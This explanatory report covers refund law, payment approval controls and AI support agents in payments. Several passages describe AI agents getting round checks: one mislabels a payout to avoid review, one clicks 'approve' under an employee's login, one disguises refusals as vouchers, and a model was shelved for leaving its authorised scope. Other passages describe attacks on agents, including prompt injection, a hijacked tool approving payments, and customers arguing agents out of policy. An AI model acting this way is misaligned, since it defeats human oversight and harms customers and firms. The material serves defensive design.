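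The current AP2 specification is also inconsistent about how to write the maximum price. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but the example beside that definition gives 100.50. A developer who follows the example may write limits in dollars, and one who reads 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the customer approved. Before going live, a firm that verifies these mandates should set a limit of $200 and check that its system refuses a purchase of $201.

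## Refunds, disputes and reimbursement

When customers ask a shop for their money back, the request often reaches an AI support agent first. A message such as "I want my $120 back" is ambiguous because people use the word "refund" for four different payments. Each has its own decision-maker and deadline, so an agent that confuses them can send a reply that breaks the law.

### Four payments with one name

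Suppose $120 has left a woman's account for a coffee grinder from the espresso company. If she bought the grinder and returned it, she is asking for a merchant's refund. If it never arrived, her bank can make a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. If somebody else used her card, the payment was unauthorised. If a fraudster posing as the shop persuaded her to transfer the money to his account, she authorised the payment herself, so she is asking for reimbursement for a scam.

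| Payment | Who decides | Deadline | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's voluntary refund | The merchant | The one in its own policy | Anything in its policy, unless the law gives the buyer a right |
| Card chargeback | The buyer's bank, then the card network if the merchant's side keeps contesting it | The network's; buyers often have about 120 days to claim | Proof that the buyer got what she ordered, or a late claim |
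| Return of an unauthorised payment | The customer's bank or payment firm | EU: end of the next business day. US debit cards and transfers: 10 business days, or longer with provisional credit | The customer authorised the payment or is committing fraud; in the EU, also gross negligence |
| Reimbursement for a scam | UK: the firm that sent the payment | 5 business days, or 35 at most if it needs more information | The customer's own fraud or gross negligence, or a claim outside the scheme |

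Merchants are often legally required to give refunds. When a consumer in the EU withdraws from an online purchase, *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires the shop to return everything she paid, including standard delivery, within 14 days. The shop may wait until it has the goods or proof that she posted them. These rules apply even if the agent's policy file contains a "no refunds" line.

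Card networks set the rules for chargebacks, but US credit card holders also have a separate right under federal law to dispute billing errors. *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, gives them 60 days from the first statement showing the error to write to the card issuer. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Because this right is separate, the issuer may owe its customer the money even if it loses the chargeback against the shop.

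### What applies now, and what the EU plans

PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, applies through national laws. It requires the customer's payment provider to refund an unauthorised payment immediately, and no later than the end of the next business day, as EBA's *Article 73* sets out. The provider can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities in writing. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. For direct debits that the customer did authorise, the customer has eight weeks to request a refund and the provider has 10 business days to answer, according to Better Regulation's *Requests for refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee*.

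If a customer disagrees and complains, PSD2 also requires the firm to answer every point within 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases (EUR-Lex, 2025). A firm does not comply if its AI agent answers only the easiest of three points and closes the ticket.

PSD2 gives people no general right to get back money they were tricked into sending. Its planned replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, would create a limited right for consumers deceived by someone impersonating their bank or payment firm. The consumer would have to report the fraud promptly to the firm and the police, and the firm could refuse a refund only by proving that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The right would not cover investment or romance scams.

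The Regulation is still a proposal. The Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026, and the European Parliament has tentatively scheduled a vote for 14 December. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* forecasts that the main refund rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the Regulation is published in early 2027.

Regulation E covers US debit cards and transfers, and protects consumers but not companies. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. If it credits the customer's account in the meantime, it can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for debit card purchases in shops or online, payments from abroad and new accounts. If the bank can't prove that the customer authorised the payment, it must cover any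 loss above the limit on the customer's liability. Customers who were tricked into making a transfer themselves generally have no claim.

The CFPB closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions in the year to June 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. But the rules remain in force, and states can bring their own cases.

The UK goes furthest in protecting scam victims. Since October 2024, a firm that sends a payment over the domestic systems Faster Payments or CHAPS has had to reimburse customers who were tricked into making it. The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, so it might cover the espresso company itself. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) caps each claim at £85,000 and lets the firm deduct up to £100 and refuse claims made more than 13 months after the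 last payment. The sending firm can recover half of what it reimbursed from the firm that received the money.

The payment firm can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it has to prove a "significant degree of carelessness". It can't use this ground or the £100 deduction against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. The scheme also excludes disputes with genuine suppliers. One customer's messages are seldom enough to tell whether an online shop that took the money and sent nothing is a fraud or merely a failing business.

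These rules may change. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days, and is considering further guidance on the standard of care, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*. It expects to decide in May 2027.

### Why a refusal needs more care

A firm that wrongly approves a $45 refund loses $45. If it wrongly refuses one, it keeps money that may legally belong to the customer, and it may never discover the mistake, because many people won't argue over $45.

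US law treats granting a claim differently from denying one. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a bank may correct an alleged error without investigating, but it may not deny a claim until it has carried out a reasonable investigation. The credit card rules work the same way, and they forbid issuers to deny a claim automatically just because the customer didn't supply a police report. Neither set of rules requires a human investigator, but an agent that has compared a message with a policy file without opening the account history has barely investigated the claim.

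Data protection law may require firms to involve a person in larger claims. Refusing to return £20,000 to a scam victim very probably affects her significantly, so the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions, or the UK's safeguards, would apply. Refusing to refund a $45 coffee tamper probably doesn't affect the customer enough for these rules to apply.

Reviewers can compare their own rejection rates with the UK figures. Firms rejected 3% of claims in the year to March 2026 because the customer had taken too little care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). If an agent recommends refusing 20% of claims on that ground, it is probably treating ordinary carelessness as gross negligence. Even without that mistake, outcomes can vary between victims. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation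 found them inconsistent, partly because some losses fall outside the scheme or its limits.

Approvals can also be hard to undo. After the deadline for resolving a US credit card dispute, the issuer generally can't take back the credit, even if it later finds proof that the customer was wrong.

### Testing a simple policy

Many firms will be tempted to let AI approve small refunds and have a person decide refusals. This is the reverse of the Portia AI demonstration described earlier, in which a person confirmed the refunds and the software sent the rejections on its own.

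Letting the agent approve some refunds saves reviewers time. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests a day, averaging $45, and the agent approves 850. Reviewing the other 150 for six minutes each takes 15 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000. By the earlier break-even formula, a $4 review of a $45 refund that catches 80% of errors pays for itself only if more than 11% of the refunds are wrong.

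The policy's weakness is fraud, since 200 false claims of $45 each would cost $9,000 without any employee seeing them. Random checks and a limit on the total refunded help more than a lower threshold, which fraudsters would soon learn to stay under.

An agent that isn't allowed to refuse a refund may still do so in practice by offering a voucher, refunding half, asking for a fourth photograph of the broken item, or closing the chat when the customer stops answering. The firm should count anything less than the full payment requested as a refusal and send it to a person, unless the customer freely chose the alternative. A helpful-sounding agent is also quite likely to suggest that the customer try the merchant first. For unauthorised payments in the United States, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists asking customers to do this among the common violations.

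The policy also ignores the calendar. Suppose four customers report a problem on Monday 1 March 2027:

| Claim | First deadline | Last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unauthorised payment | Refund by 2 March | None later, unless the firm suspects and reports fraud |
| UK, scam | Decide by 8 March | 21 April in England, if the firm is waiting for information |
| US, debit card purchase | Finish or give provisional credit by 15 March | 30 May |
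| US, credit card billing error | Acknowledge by 31 March | Two billing cycles, and 30 May at the latest |

If staff take cases from a single queue in order of arrival, they could miss the EU deadline while studying a US credit card claim that has weeks to run. The queue should put the nearest legal deadline first, and the software should have a default action for cases nobody has decided in time. It can post the provisional credit automatically for the US debit card. It should refund the unauthorised EU payment unless a person has recorded grounds to suspect fraud.

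UK scam claims need an exception to instant approval, because the sending firm must notify the receiving firm within two hours and let it submit evidence before deciding. Software is well suited to sending the notice. Speed isn't usually the problem with these claims. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports that firms closed 83% of claims within five business days in the scheme's first ten months.

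So the policy is sound for merchants' refunds, as long as the total is limited. For the other three payments, the type of claim matters more than its size.

### How reliably agents follow a refund policy

Researchers usually test service agents on simulated customers. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the agent gets a written policy and tools for changing orders in a database. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), every τ²-bench task it uses requires either a refusal or an action, and the agent succeeds only if the database and its statements to the customer are both correct. A firm should ask a vendor for separate scores on the two kinds of task. An agent that approves everything never wrongly refuses anyone, so its average score could look passable.

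Evidence on the consistency of AI agents is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) ran 100 of its 2,500 complaint scenarios five times with three models and found that overall performance stayed consistent.

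The two findings are compatible because a steady average doesn't show how reliably an agent handles a single customer's request. Two agents could each handle 90% of requests correctly, with one always failing on the same tenth and the other failing at random. Both would score about 90% in every run. But if each handled every request eight times, the first would be right all eight times on 90% of requests, and the second on only about 43% (0.9⁸).

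Researchers write this measure as pass^k, here with k = 8. It is easy to confuse with the share of tasks that an agent gets right *at least once*, on which the erratic agent would score almost 100%. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) confuses the two when it describes τ-bench, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means.

A dishonest customer benefits from an inconsistent agent because he needs only one success. If the agent wrongly approves his request 10% of the time, he has a 57% chance of getting the money at least once in eight new chats. The agent should therefore see every earlier decision about the same sale, and any request repeated after a refusal should go to a person.

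Customers can also try to argue an agent into breaking policy. Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, simulated customers who used their knowledge of the policy to do this. These customers succeeded more often than standard jailbreaks or emotional appeals, and simple defences only partly helped. Newer models may resist better, but a firm should check this on its own agent and policy before it lets the agent pay anyone.

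Sometimes an unclear policy causes the error. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* notes that small ambiguities in the rules can change whether an agent's attempt counts as a success, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking whether the "correct" answers in such tests comply with the tests' own policies. *DRIP-R* (2026) studies retail decisions under ambiguous policies and scores separately how well the outcome serves the customer and the company. A shop that accepts returns "within a reasonable time" should expect even good employees to disagree about which returns qualify. Setting a specific limit, such as 30 days, would help more than buying a better model.

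### The promise as well as the payment

An agent can cost a firm money without using a payment tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not apply the policy after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused him the reduced fare.

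Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

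This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, but its reasoning is ordinary, and a firm elsewhere shouldn't count on a different result. Human approval of refusals would not have prevented the error, because Air Canada's staff applied the written policy correctly but didn't give weight to what the chatbot had promised. Anyone deciding whether to refuse a refund should therefore see the whole conversation beside the policy, and the agent should wait until an ordinary program has checked the sale before telling customers they qualify.

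### Laundering money through a refund

A refund can also help a criminal disguise where money came from. Suppose a buyer owes the espresso company $1,150 for a machine and pays $11,500. He apologises for the extra zero and asks the company to send the $10,350 difference to another account. If the company does so, the money in that account appears to come from a legitimate business, with an invoice and an email to explain it.

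If he paid with a stolen card, the shop loses money too, because the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes back the $11,500 after the shop has already handed over the machine and the $10,350. In another version, the shop's owner is part of the scheme, and the sales and refunds are both fake.

The payment firm should look for overpayments, refunds without a matching sale and refunds to accounts that never paid. An AI support agent that finds one of these should pass the case to a person and give the customer a neutral answer, because tipping off the customer is banned. Returning suspect money to its source may be unlawful before the firm has made a report.

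### The fixed rules

Most of this trouble disappears if an ordinary program outside the model enforces a few rules on every merchant's refund.

**The money goes back to the original payment method.** This defeats the overpayment scheme and generally has legal support. The EU's consumer directive requires traders to refund buyers by the same means of payment they used, unless the buyer expressly agrees to another, and *Time limits and means of reimbursement by the trader* does the same for digital content. Neither lets the buyer insist on a different account. UK scam reimbursements also normally go to the account the payment came from.

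**Refunds never add up to more than the sale.** With A for the total the buyer paid, including delivery, R for refunds already made or under way, and C for chargebacks and other credits, a new refund r has to satisfy

r ≤ A − R − C

If the woman with the $120 grinder has already been refunded $30 for a scratch, the program will pay her at most $90. If her bank has taken back the full $120, it will pay nothing. The formula allows several partial refunds but prevents the same money from being refunded twice. The program has to set the amount aside before paying, because otherwise it could read R as zero for two requests made in the same second.

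Corrections required by law need a separate route because they can exceed the original payment. A US bank that corrects an error under Regulation E must also refund any fees the error caused and add any interest due. These corrections can also lead to double payment. In the CFPB's example, a card issuer credits $100 to a customer, and the shop later refunds the same $100. The issuer is then allowed to reverse its credit.

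As with payouts, the firm needs to **cap the running total**, here with limits for each customer, each shop and the agent as a whole.

### A different bank account

A customer who paid $120 by card writes that he has cancelled the card and asks for the refund in his bank account. The fixed rule forbids software to send this refund, even though the authority matrix alone would allow it because $120 is below the $250 at which changed payment details were worth a review.

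The agent should offer to refund the cancelled card anyway. The refund usually reaches the customer, since the issuing bank can credit the replacement card or his account. If the bank sends the money back, the agent prepares the case and a person decides. That person confirms the request using contact details held before the request arrived, checks that the new account is in the customer's name, and keeps the bank's rejection on file.

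The record matters because a bank transfer has no link to the card sale. If the customer later requests a chargeback for the same $120, the shop must show that it has already repaid him. If the refund request came from a thief who had taken over his email, the shop will have paid the thief $120 and will still owe the customer his money.

### Four hundred refunds in an hour

An agent issues 400 refunds of $45 in an hour, totaling $18,000. Each goes to the original card, none exceeds the sale, and no customer gets two, so they would trigger neither the other rules nor a per-customer limit. The cause might be a cancelled delivery round, in which case the refunds are correct, but it might also be a faulty update or a false claim that people are copying from a forum.

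The firm doesn't have to know which in advance. If it is prepared to lose $3,000 to a single fault and expects to recover nothing, the cap allows 66 refunds, or $2,970. At one refund every nine seconds, the agent reaches the cap in about ten minutes. The other 334 requests, worth $15,030, wait in a queue without being refused.

An employee then opens ten of the 66 and compares the reasons with the shop's delivery records. If the deliveries failed, two approvers can raise the cap and release the rest together, well within the EU's 14 days. If the deliveries arrived, the employee stops the agent. The $2,970 came out of the shop's balance, so if the payment firm's own agent made the mistake, the firm will probably have to put the money back. As with payouts, the count should restart only after such a check.

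## Separating preparation from approval in the system

A cap on refunds works only if the agent cannot raise it or pay by another route. Likewise, any action reserved for people must be one the agent cannot carry out alone. If the agent's login can send money, the rule that a person must approve first holds only as long as the agent follows it.

A safer design gives the agent no credential (a password, key or token that proves authority to a system) for releasing money, closing an account or lifting a hold. The agent can create a proposal, such as "pay the espresso company $8,000", and a separate program carries it out once a person approves it.

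### An instruction in a prompt is not a permission

Permissions can block unapproved payouts because the bank's system checks the credential and refuses any request that lacks the right one, whatever text accompanies it. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never release a payout without approval", is only more text for the model to process, along with the customer's email and the invoice. The model will probably follow it most of the time.

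In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem until developers made them treat user input purely as data. He doubts that language models will ever get such a complete fix. Filters for known attack phrases help little because attackers can always reword them. He recommends ordinary, predictable safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

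He also passes on a useful rule from two developers that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The espresso company may ask for its payouts to go to a new bank account but can't approve the change, so an agent that reads the company's emails shouldn't be able to approve it either.

An AI model can also fail to follow instructions when no attacker is involved. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

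### From proposal to payment

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a company whose procurement agent has broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks normal because every action came from a trusted agent. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

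The guidance recommends separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. For example, suppose the espresso company asks a payment firm to send its next $8,000 payout to a new account.

1. The agent creates a proposal containing the account number, the amount and the evidence, including the shop's telephone number from before the request.
2. An ordinary program checks that the firm owes the shop $8,000 and that no hold applies, then looks up the required number of approvers. It works out the type of action from the data, because an agent could otherwise label a payout "internal adjustment" and avoid review.
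3. The program assigns an approver who has a high enough limit and satisfies the maker-checker rule. The agent has no say in this, so nobody can use it to send doubtful cases to whoever approves fastest.
4. The approver reads the evidence, calls the shop on the old number and approves that version of the proposal.
5. A separate execution service checks the approval and sends the money. Only this service holds the bank credential, and it ignores any message from the agent that a payment "has been approved".
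6. Each program records its own step in a log that the agent can't change.

The same steps work for closing an account or lifting a hold. For actions that are automatic under the authority matrix, the execution service accepts a pass from the rule check instead of a person's approval.

| Who or what | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Read the records for its current case and create proposals | Approve, pay, close an account, lift a hold or edit the log |
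| Rule-check program | Stop a proposal or send it to an approver | Give a person's approval |
| Approver | Approve or refuse a proposal | Edit the proposal or send money directly |
| Execution service | Carry out an approved proposal | Create or approve one |
| Rule administrator | Propose a new threshold | Put it into effect alone |

In Stripe's compliance system, such controls could go in the software that runs the model's tools. Phillippi and Cui write that when the model outputs a tool request, this software pauses the model, runs the tool and returns the result. Because the model only writes a request, ordinary code can refuse it. A firm could put a "create proposal" tool behind the same kind of check.

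The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also recommends checking authority at each request and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when needed. In another of its scenarios, a support system checks a scheduling tool's access only once, at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can then reach account functions and, from there, the agents that handle billing and refunds.

An agent that operates an employee's web browser could also get around the separation by clicking "approve" under the employee's login. Approval should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as the employee's touch on a physical security key.

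The agencies go further and advise using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out much of the preparation described so far, including Stripe's, because compliance files contain a lot of sensitive data. An agent's mistakes are less dangerous when it can't make payments, but it still handles sensitive documents such as passport scans, which is a good reason to limit it to the case it is working on.

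### An approval for one account and one amount

Payment law contains a good model for approval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which is in force, sets out how payment firms must check that a payer is genuine. Where the rules on online payments require this check, Article 5 ties the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Under Article 4, the firm may accept each code only once. The UK has a matching article in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*. These rules cover customers, not a firm's own staff, but a staff member's approval could also be reused or applied to a payment that has since changed.

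Suppose the approver agrees to send $8,000 to the account ending 4471. That approval shouldn't work for $80,000, for the account ending 9026 or for a second payment of $8,000. The firm can ensure this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, or fingerprint, that changes if even one digit of the data changes:

F = H(proposal number, action, account, amount, currency, evidence version)

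The approver signs the fingerprint F with a digital key that nobody else can use. Before paying, the execution service recalculates F from the data it is about to send to the bank. It pays only if the result matches the signed fingerprint and the approval hasn't expired or been used. A thief who changes the account number can calculate a new fingerprint but can't sign it.

The evidence version protects against changes to the supporting documents after approval. Suppose the approver relied on a form signed by the shop's owner, and the agent later replaces it with one signed by a former director. The account and amount are the same, but nobody has approved the payment on the new evidence. Replacing the form therefore creates a new version of the proposal, which needs a new approval.

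This will sometimes cancel an approval over a corrected spelling. Exempting "minor" edits would be a mistake, because someone, or more likely software, would have to decide which edits are minor. Freezing the proposal when the approver opens it is simpler. The fingerprint can't cover events outside the file, such as a new name on a sanctions list, so the execution service has to repeat the checks for sanctions, holds and available funds just before it pays.

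The EU rules do not specify how to identify the payee, but the EBA gives the international bank account number (IBAN) as one option. An account number is much safer here than a name, which a thief can copy.

For a batch of payments, the authentication code required by EU rules has to match the total and the specified payees. That wouldn't be enough for a payout run, because amounts could be swapped within the file. If it contains $8,000 for the espresso company and $84,000 for a furniture shop, swapping the two changes neither the total nor the payees. The approver should therefore sign a fingerprint of the whole file.

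Like AP2's trusted surface, the approval screen must come from ordinary code, using the same data that goes into the fingerprint. If the agent writes the screen, it may show a payment to 4471 while the approver signs one to 9026. The EU rules also require firms to protect the information shown to the payer from alteration.

### A refusal that became an approval

In March 2015 Gerhard Wisser, who had been on OFAC's SDN List for six years, applied for an American Express prepaid travel card at a bank outside the United States. When the bank entered his details, American Express's screening system flagged him and returned several "declined" messages. The bank kept trying until the system timed out, which triggered an automatic approval.

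The system then sent the application to an analyst, who wrongly decided that the applicant was not the listed man and put him on an "Accept List". By 19 May the applicant had made 41 transactions totalling $35,246.82. That total includes most of the money twice, because he loaded about $17,655 onto the card and then withdrew nearly all of it from cash machines in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

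In this case, which is separate from the 2022 one mentioned earlier, OFAC (2020) issued a formal finding of violation without a penalty. It called the automatic approval a "critical shortcoming" of the company's compliance programme. The analyst cleared Wisser the same day, so the time-out was only part of the cause, and holding the application might have delayed his card by only a few hours. But the fault could also have let through listed people whom an analyst would have recognised.

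The law firm HSF Kramer points out that American Express apparently didn't know that anyone could override its system this way, and that the problem began at another company. Testing ordinary requests one at a time would probably not have exposed the fault. If 0.5% of attempts get through because the system times out, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The EU's authentication rules limit guessing by blocking the payer after at most five failed attempts in a row. A similar limit would help, though five attempts would still have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

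The execution service should make a payment only when it receives a clear "yes". If it stops payments only on a "no", a payment will go through when there is no answer, and someone could exploit this by causing a time-out. The system should add repeated attempts to the existing case, so that a refusal stands until a person changes it.

| Failure | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
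| The rule check times out | Keeps the action on hold | Find the fault and run the check again |
| Approvers have a backlog | Keeps every action on hold, with the nearest legal deadline first | Bring in more approvers |
| The sanctions list is missing or out of date | Holds every payment that needs screening | Load the current list and confirm it is complete |
| The evidence won't open | Disables the approve button | Restore the file or ask for a new copy |
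| The log is unavailable | Stops the execution service | Restore the log before releasing anything |

A backlog needs the same treatment as a time-out, as the Payoneer case illustrates. A missing list is harder to notice, because if an update leaves the list file empty, the software will find no matches and report that all payments are clear. The program should check the file's date and number of entries before using it. If yesterday's list had 17,000 entries and today's has 40, screening should stop.

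Legal deadlines keep running while an action is on hold, so each hold needs a named person to deal with it and a time at which it passes to someone more senior. A hold should not expire, except on the overdue refunds described in the previous section.

### What an auditor needs to find

The firm has to store what happened at the time, because an auditor who asks in 2030 why this $8,000 went to a new account can't find out by running the agent again. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Stripe's cloud supplier, retires models on six months' notice.

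| What to record | Example for the payout |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Request form, ledger balance of $8,000 and telephone number on file, as evidence version 3 |
| Model version | The model that answered, and the version of its instructions |
| Recommendation | "Pay if the owner confirms the new account by telephone" |
| Evidence opened | Request form and contact history; ledger not opened |
| Approver | A. Novak, authorised up to $10,000 |
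| Reason | "Called the old number. The owner confirmed the new account." |
| Time | Proposed 10:05, approved 10:20, paid 10:21 |
| Rules applied | Threshold version 14 and that morning's sanctions list |
| Result | Bank reference, amount and receiving account |

The record must name the model version that produced the answer. According to Phillippi and Cui, Stripe sends its model requests through a shared service that can switch to another model when the usual one is unavailable. A record that listed only the default model would be wrong for some cases, perhaps the ones an auditor is investigating.

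AWS advises financial firms to trace an agent's inputs, reasoning steps, outputs and tool use, and Stripe can retrieve the full log of every past run. This trace helps explain a bad recommendation, but the firm also needs to know what the approver did with the recommendation. A record of which documents the approver opened would show if they approved 50 new accounts without opening a single form, although it can't prove that they read the documents they opened.

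Long agent runs produce large, repetitive logs, so the firm should keep a short decision record that links to the full trace. The trace should also include failed requests. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so a series of refused tool calls may be an early warning of an attack.

The agent should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review every request to delete one. The firm can make tampering easier to detect by storing a fingerprint of the previous log entry in each new one. An auditor should begin with the bank statement and trace payments back to their approvals, because starting from the approvals would miss any payment that went out without one.

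### Emergencies and outside suppliers

If the approval system breaks down on a Friday evening while 300 shops are waiting for money to pay their staff, and the firm has no plan, somebody will probably share a password. The firm should instead have an emergency credential that two people must unlock together. It should cover one kind of action up to a fixed total, expire after an hour and alert the compliance officer at once. Somebody who wasn't involved should review its use on the next working day.

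This fits the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to grant high-level access only for the task at hand and to revoke it immediately afterwards. The emergency credential shouldn't be able to lift a sanctions hold, because a software failure doesn't make a prohibited payment legal. Staff should also practise the procedure, since Citigroup's $81 trillion entry was made on a rarely used backup screen.

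Suppliers need the same limits as the agent. Their support engineers often have administrator access, which can undo the separation if it includes the bank credential or the approval records. The firm should grant such access for a single repair, watch what the engineer does and then remove it.

A supplier can also change the firm's decisions without logging in, for example by releasing a new model that closes alerts the old one would have sent to a person. The security agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, so that the firm tests each update before using it. Partners that only send data can affect the firm's decisions too, as the bank's repeated attempts in the American Express case illustrate.

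### Whoever sets the threshold

Suppose the sanctions software raises an alert when two names score at least 85 for similarity, and the name on the payment to Abdurrahman scores 88. If an administrator raises the threshold to 90, the software doesn't raise an alert. The payment goes through, and the log contains no approval because nobody was asked for one. An employee could similarly raise the limit for automatic refunds from $45 to $5,000 at 9:00, let 30 refunds through and restore the limit at 9:10.

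A threshold change should therefore go through the same steps as a payment, with the two approvers that the authority matrix requires for a less strict setting. They need to see what a change from 85 to 90 would do. The system can rerun last month's cases, list every alert that would disappear, and test the new threshold on known matches.

EU payment law applies the same precaution to customers. Article 13 of the European Commission's rules requires strong authentication when a payer creates or changes a list of trusted recipients, because later payments to those recipients can skip it. The American Express "Accept List" was a comparable standing exception, and one analyst's mistake put Wisser on it.

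Many other settings have a similar effect to thresholds, including the agent's instructions, the length of a time-out, the list of approvers and each approver's limit. Changes to any of them need the same control. A US bank can't rely on its regulators' model risk guidance to cover prompt changes, because that guidance excludes generative AI.

The security agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve. Amazon's sanctions screening only partly meets that standard, because the agents produce the confidence score that determines whether a case goes to an investigator. If a new model gives higher confidence scores without being more accurate, fewer cases will reach a person at the same threshold. The firm should therefore treat a new model as a threshold change and, before it goes live, count how many known difficult cases still reach a person.

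## Testing whether human approval works

Sending difficult cases to a person helps only if the person decides them correctly. At both PayPal and American Express, screening software found a sanctioned customer, but staff let the payments continue. A reviewer could make the same mistakes after reading an AI recommendation, although OFAC doesn't mention such recommendations in its accounts of the two cases.

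### Six dismissals and a lifted suspension

In January 2009 the US State Department sanctioned Kursad Zafer Cire, a PayPal customer. PayPal's filter wasn't working properly and didn't flag his account until the end of July. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, the first employee to see the alert thought it was only meant to confirm Cire's name and address, and dismissed it. The filter flagged the account four more times by mid-November. Each time, a different employee dismissed the alert as an apparent duplicate because colleagues had dismissed the earlier ones.

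The sixth alert came in February 2013. This time the employee followed the procedure, restricted the account and asked for documents. Cire's passport showed the same date and place of birth as the list entry. The employee still dismissed the alert, apparently without understanding why the filter had raised it. PayPal blocked the account after the seventh alert, in April.

By then PayPal had processed 136 payments for him totalling $7,091.77, all after the second dismissal. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015) calls this part of the case egregious and sets its base penalty, the starting point for a settlement, at $17 million. The other 350 payments were worth about five times as much but added only $18,443 to the base penalty. PayPal settled the whole case for $7,658,300.

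The American Express case began in May 2018, when OFAC added Walter Alexander Del Nogal Marquez to its sanctions list. He had an extra card on another person's account. Within days the software raised a "high confidence" alert that matched his name, date of birth and Venezuelan identity number, according to OFAC (2022). An analyst closed the alert, although the company's procedure required a second review.

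In late June another analyst, following up a media alert, noticed Marquez's connection to the account, and American Express suspended the account's cards. The employee who entered the suspension didn't note that it concerned sanctions. When the account holder called the next day, a customer service employee lifted it. The anti-money-laundering team caught this a day later and ordered a new suspension, but the staff who entered it used the wrong code. American Express settled 214 apparent violations, totaling $155,189.42, for $430,500.

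| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal, first alert | A possible match | Training in what the alert meant |
| PayPal, next four alerts | A history of dismissals | Evidence about the customer, which nobody had requested |
| PayPal, sixth alert | A passport that matched the list entry | Training, or a clear explanation of the alert |
| American Express, first analyst | Three matching details | Authority to close the alert without a second review |
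| American Express, customer service | A caller asking about the account | Evidence that the suspension concerned sanctions |
| American Express, second suspension | A correct instruction | Training in the codes, or codes that were harder to confuse |

OFAC doesn't mention workload in either case, so it's unclear whether more time would have helped. It probably wouldn't have changed the outcome of the sixth PayPal review, because the employee had already collected the decisive document.

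At American Express, the first analyst could skip the second review and the customer service employee could lift a sanctions restriction, though neither should have been able to. The company has since introduced a suspension code that nobody can remove without the sanctions team's approval. It also notifies compliance managers when somebody closes a high-confidence alert without a second review.

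### Five questions about a reviewer

The EU's AML Regulation will require meaningful human intervention in some decisions but does not define the term. Data protection authorities have been interpreting a similar phrase for longer, so their guidance is a useful starting point, although data protection law protects individuals, not companies.

In its March 2026 draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and to have the authority to alter it. The reviewer must also be trained in the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. Every decision needs this review before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Under a similar rule in the EU, a firm could not open an account and have someone examine the file hours later.

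The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is not final. According to the ICO, it is open to consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice.

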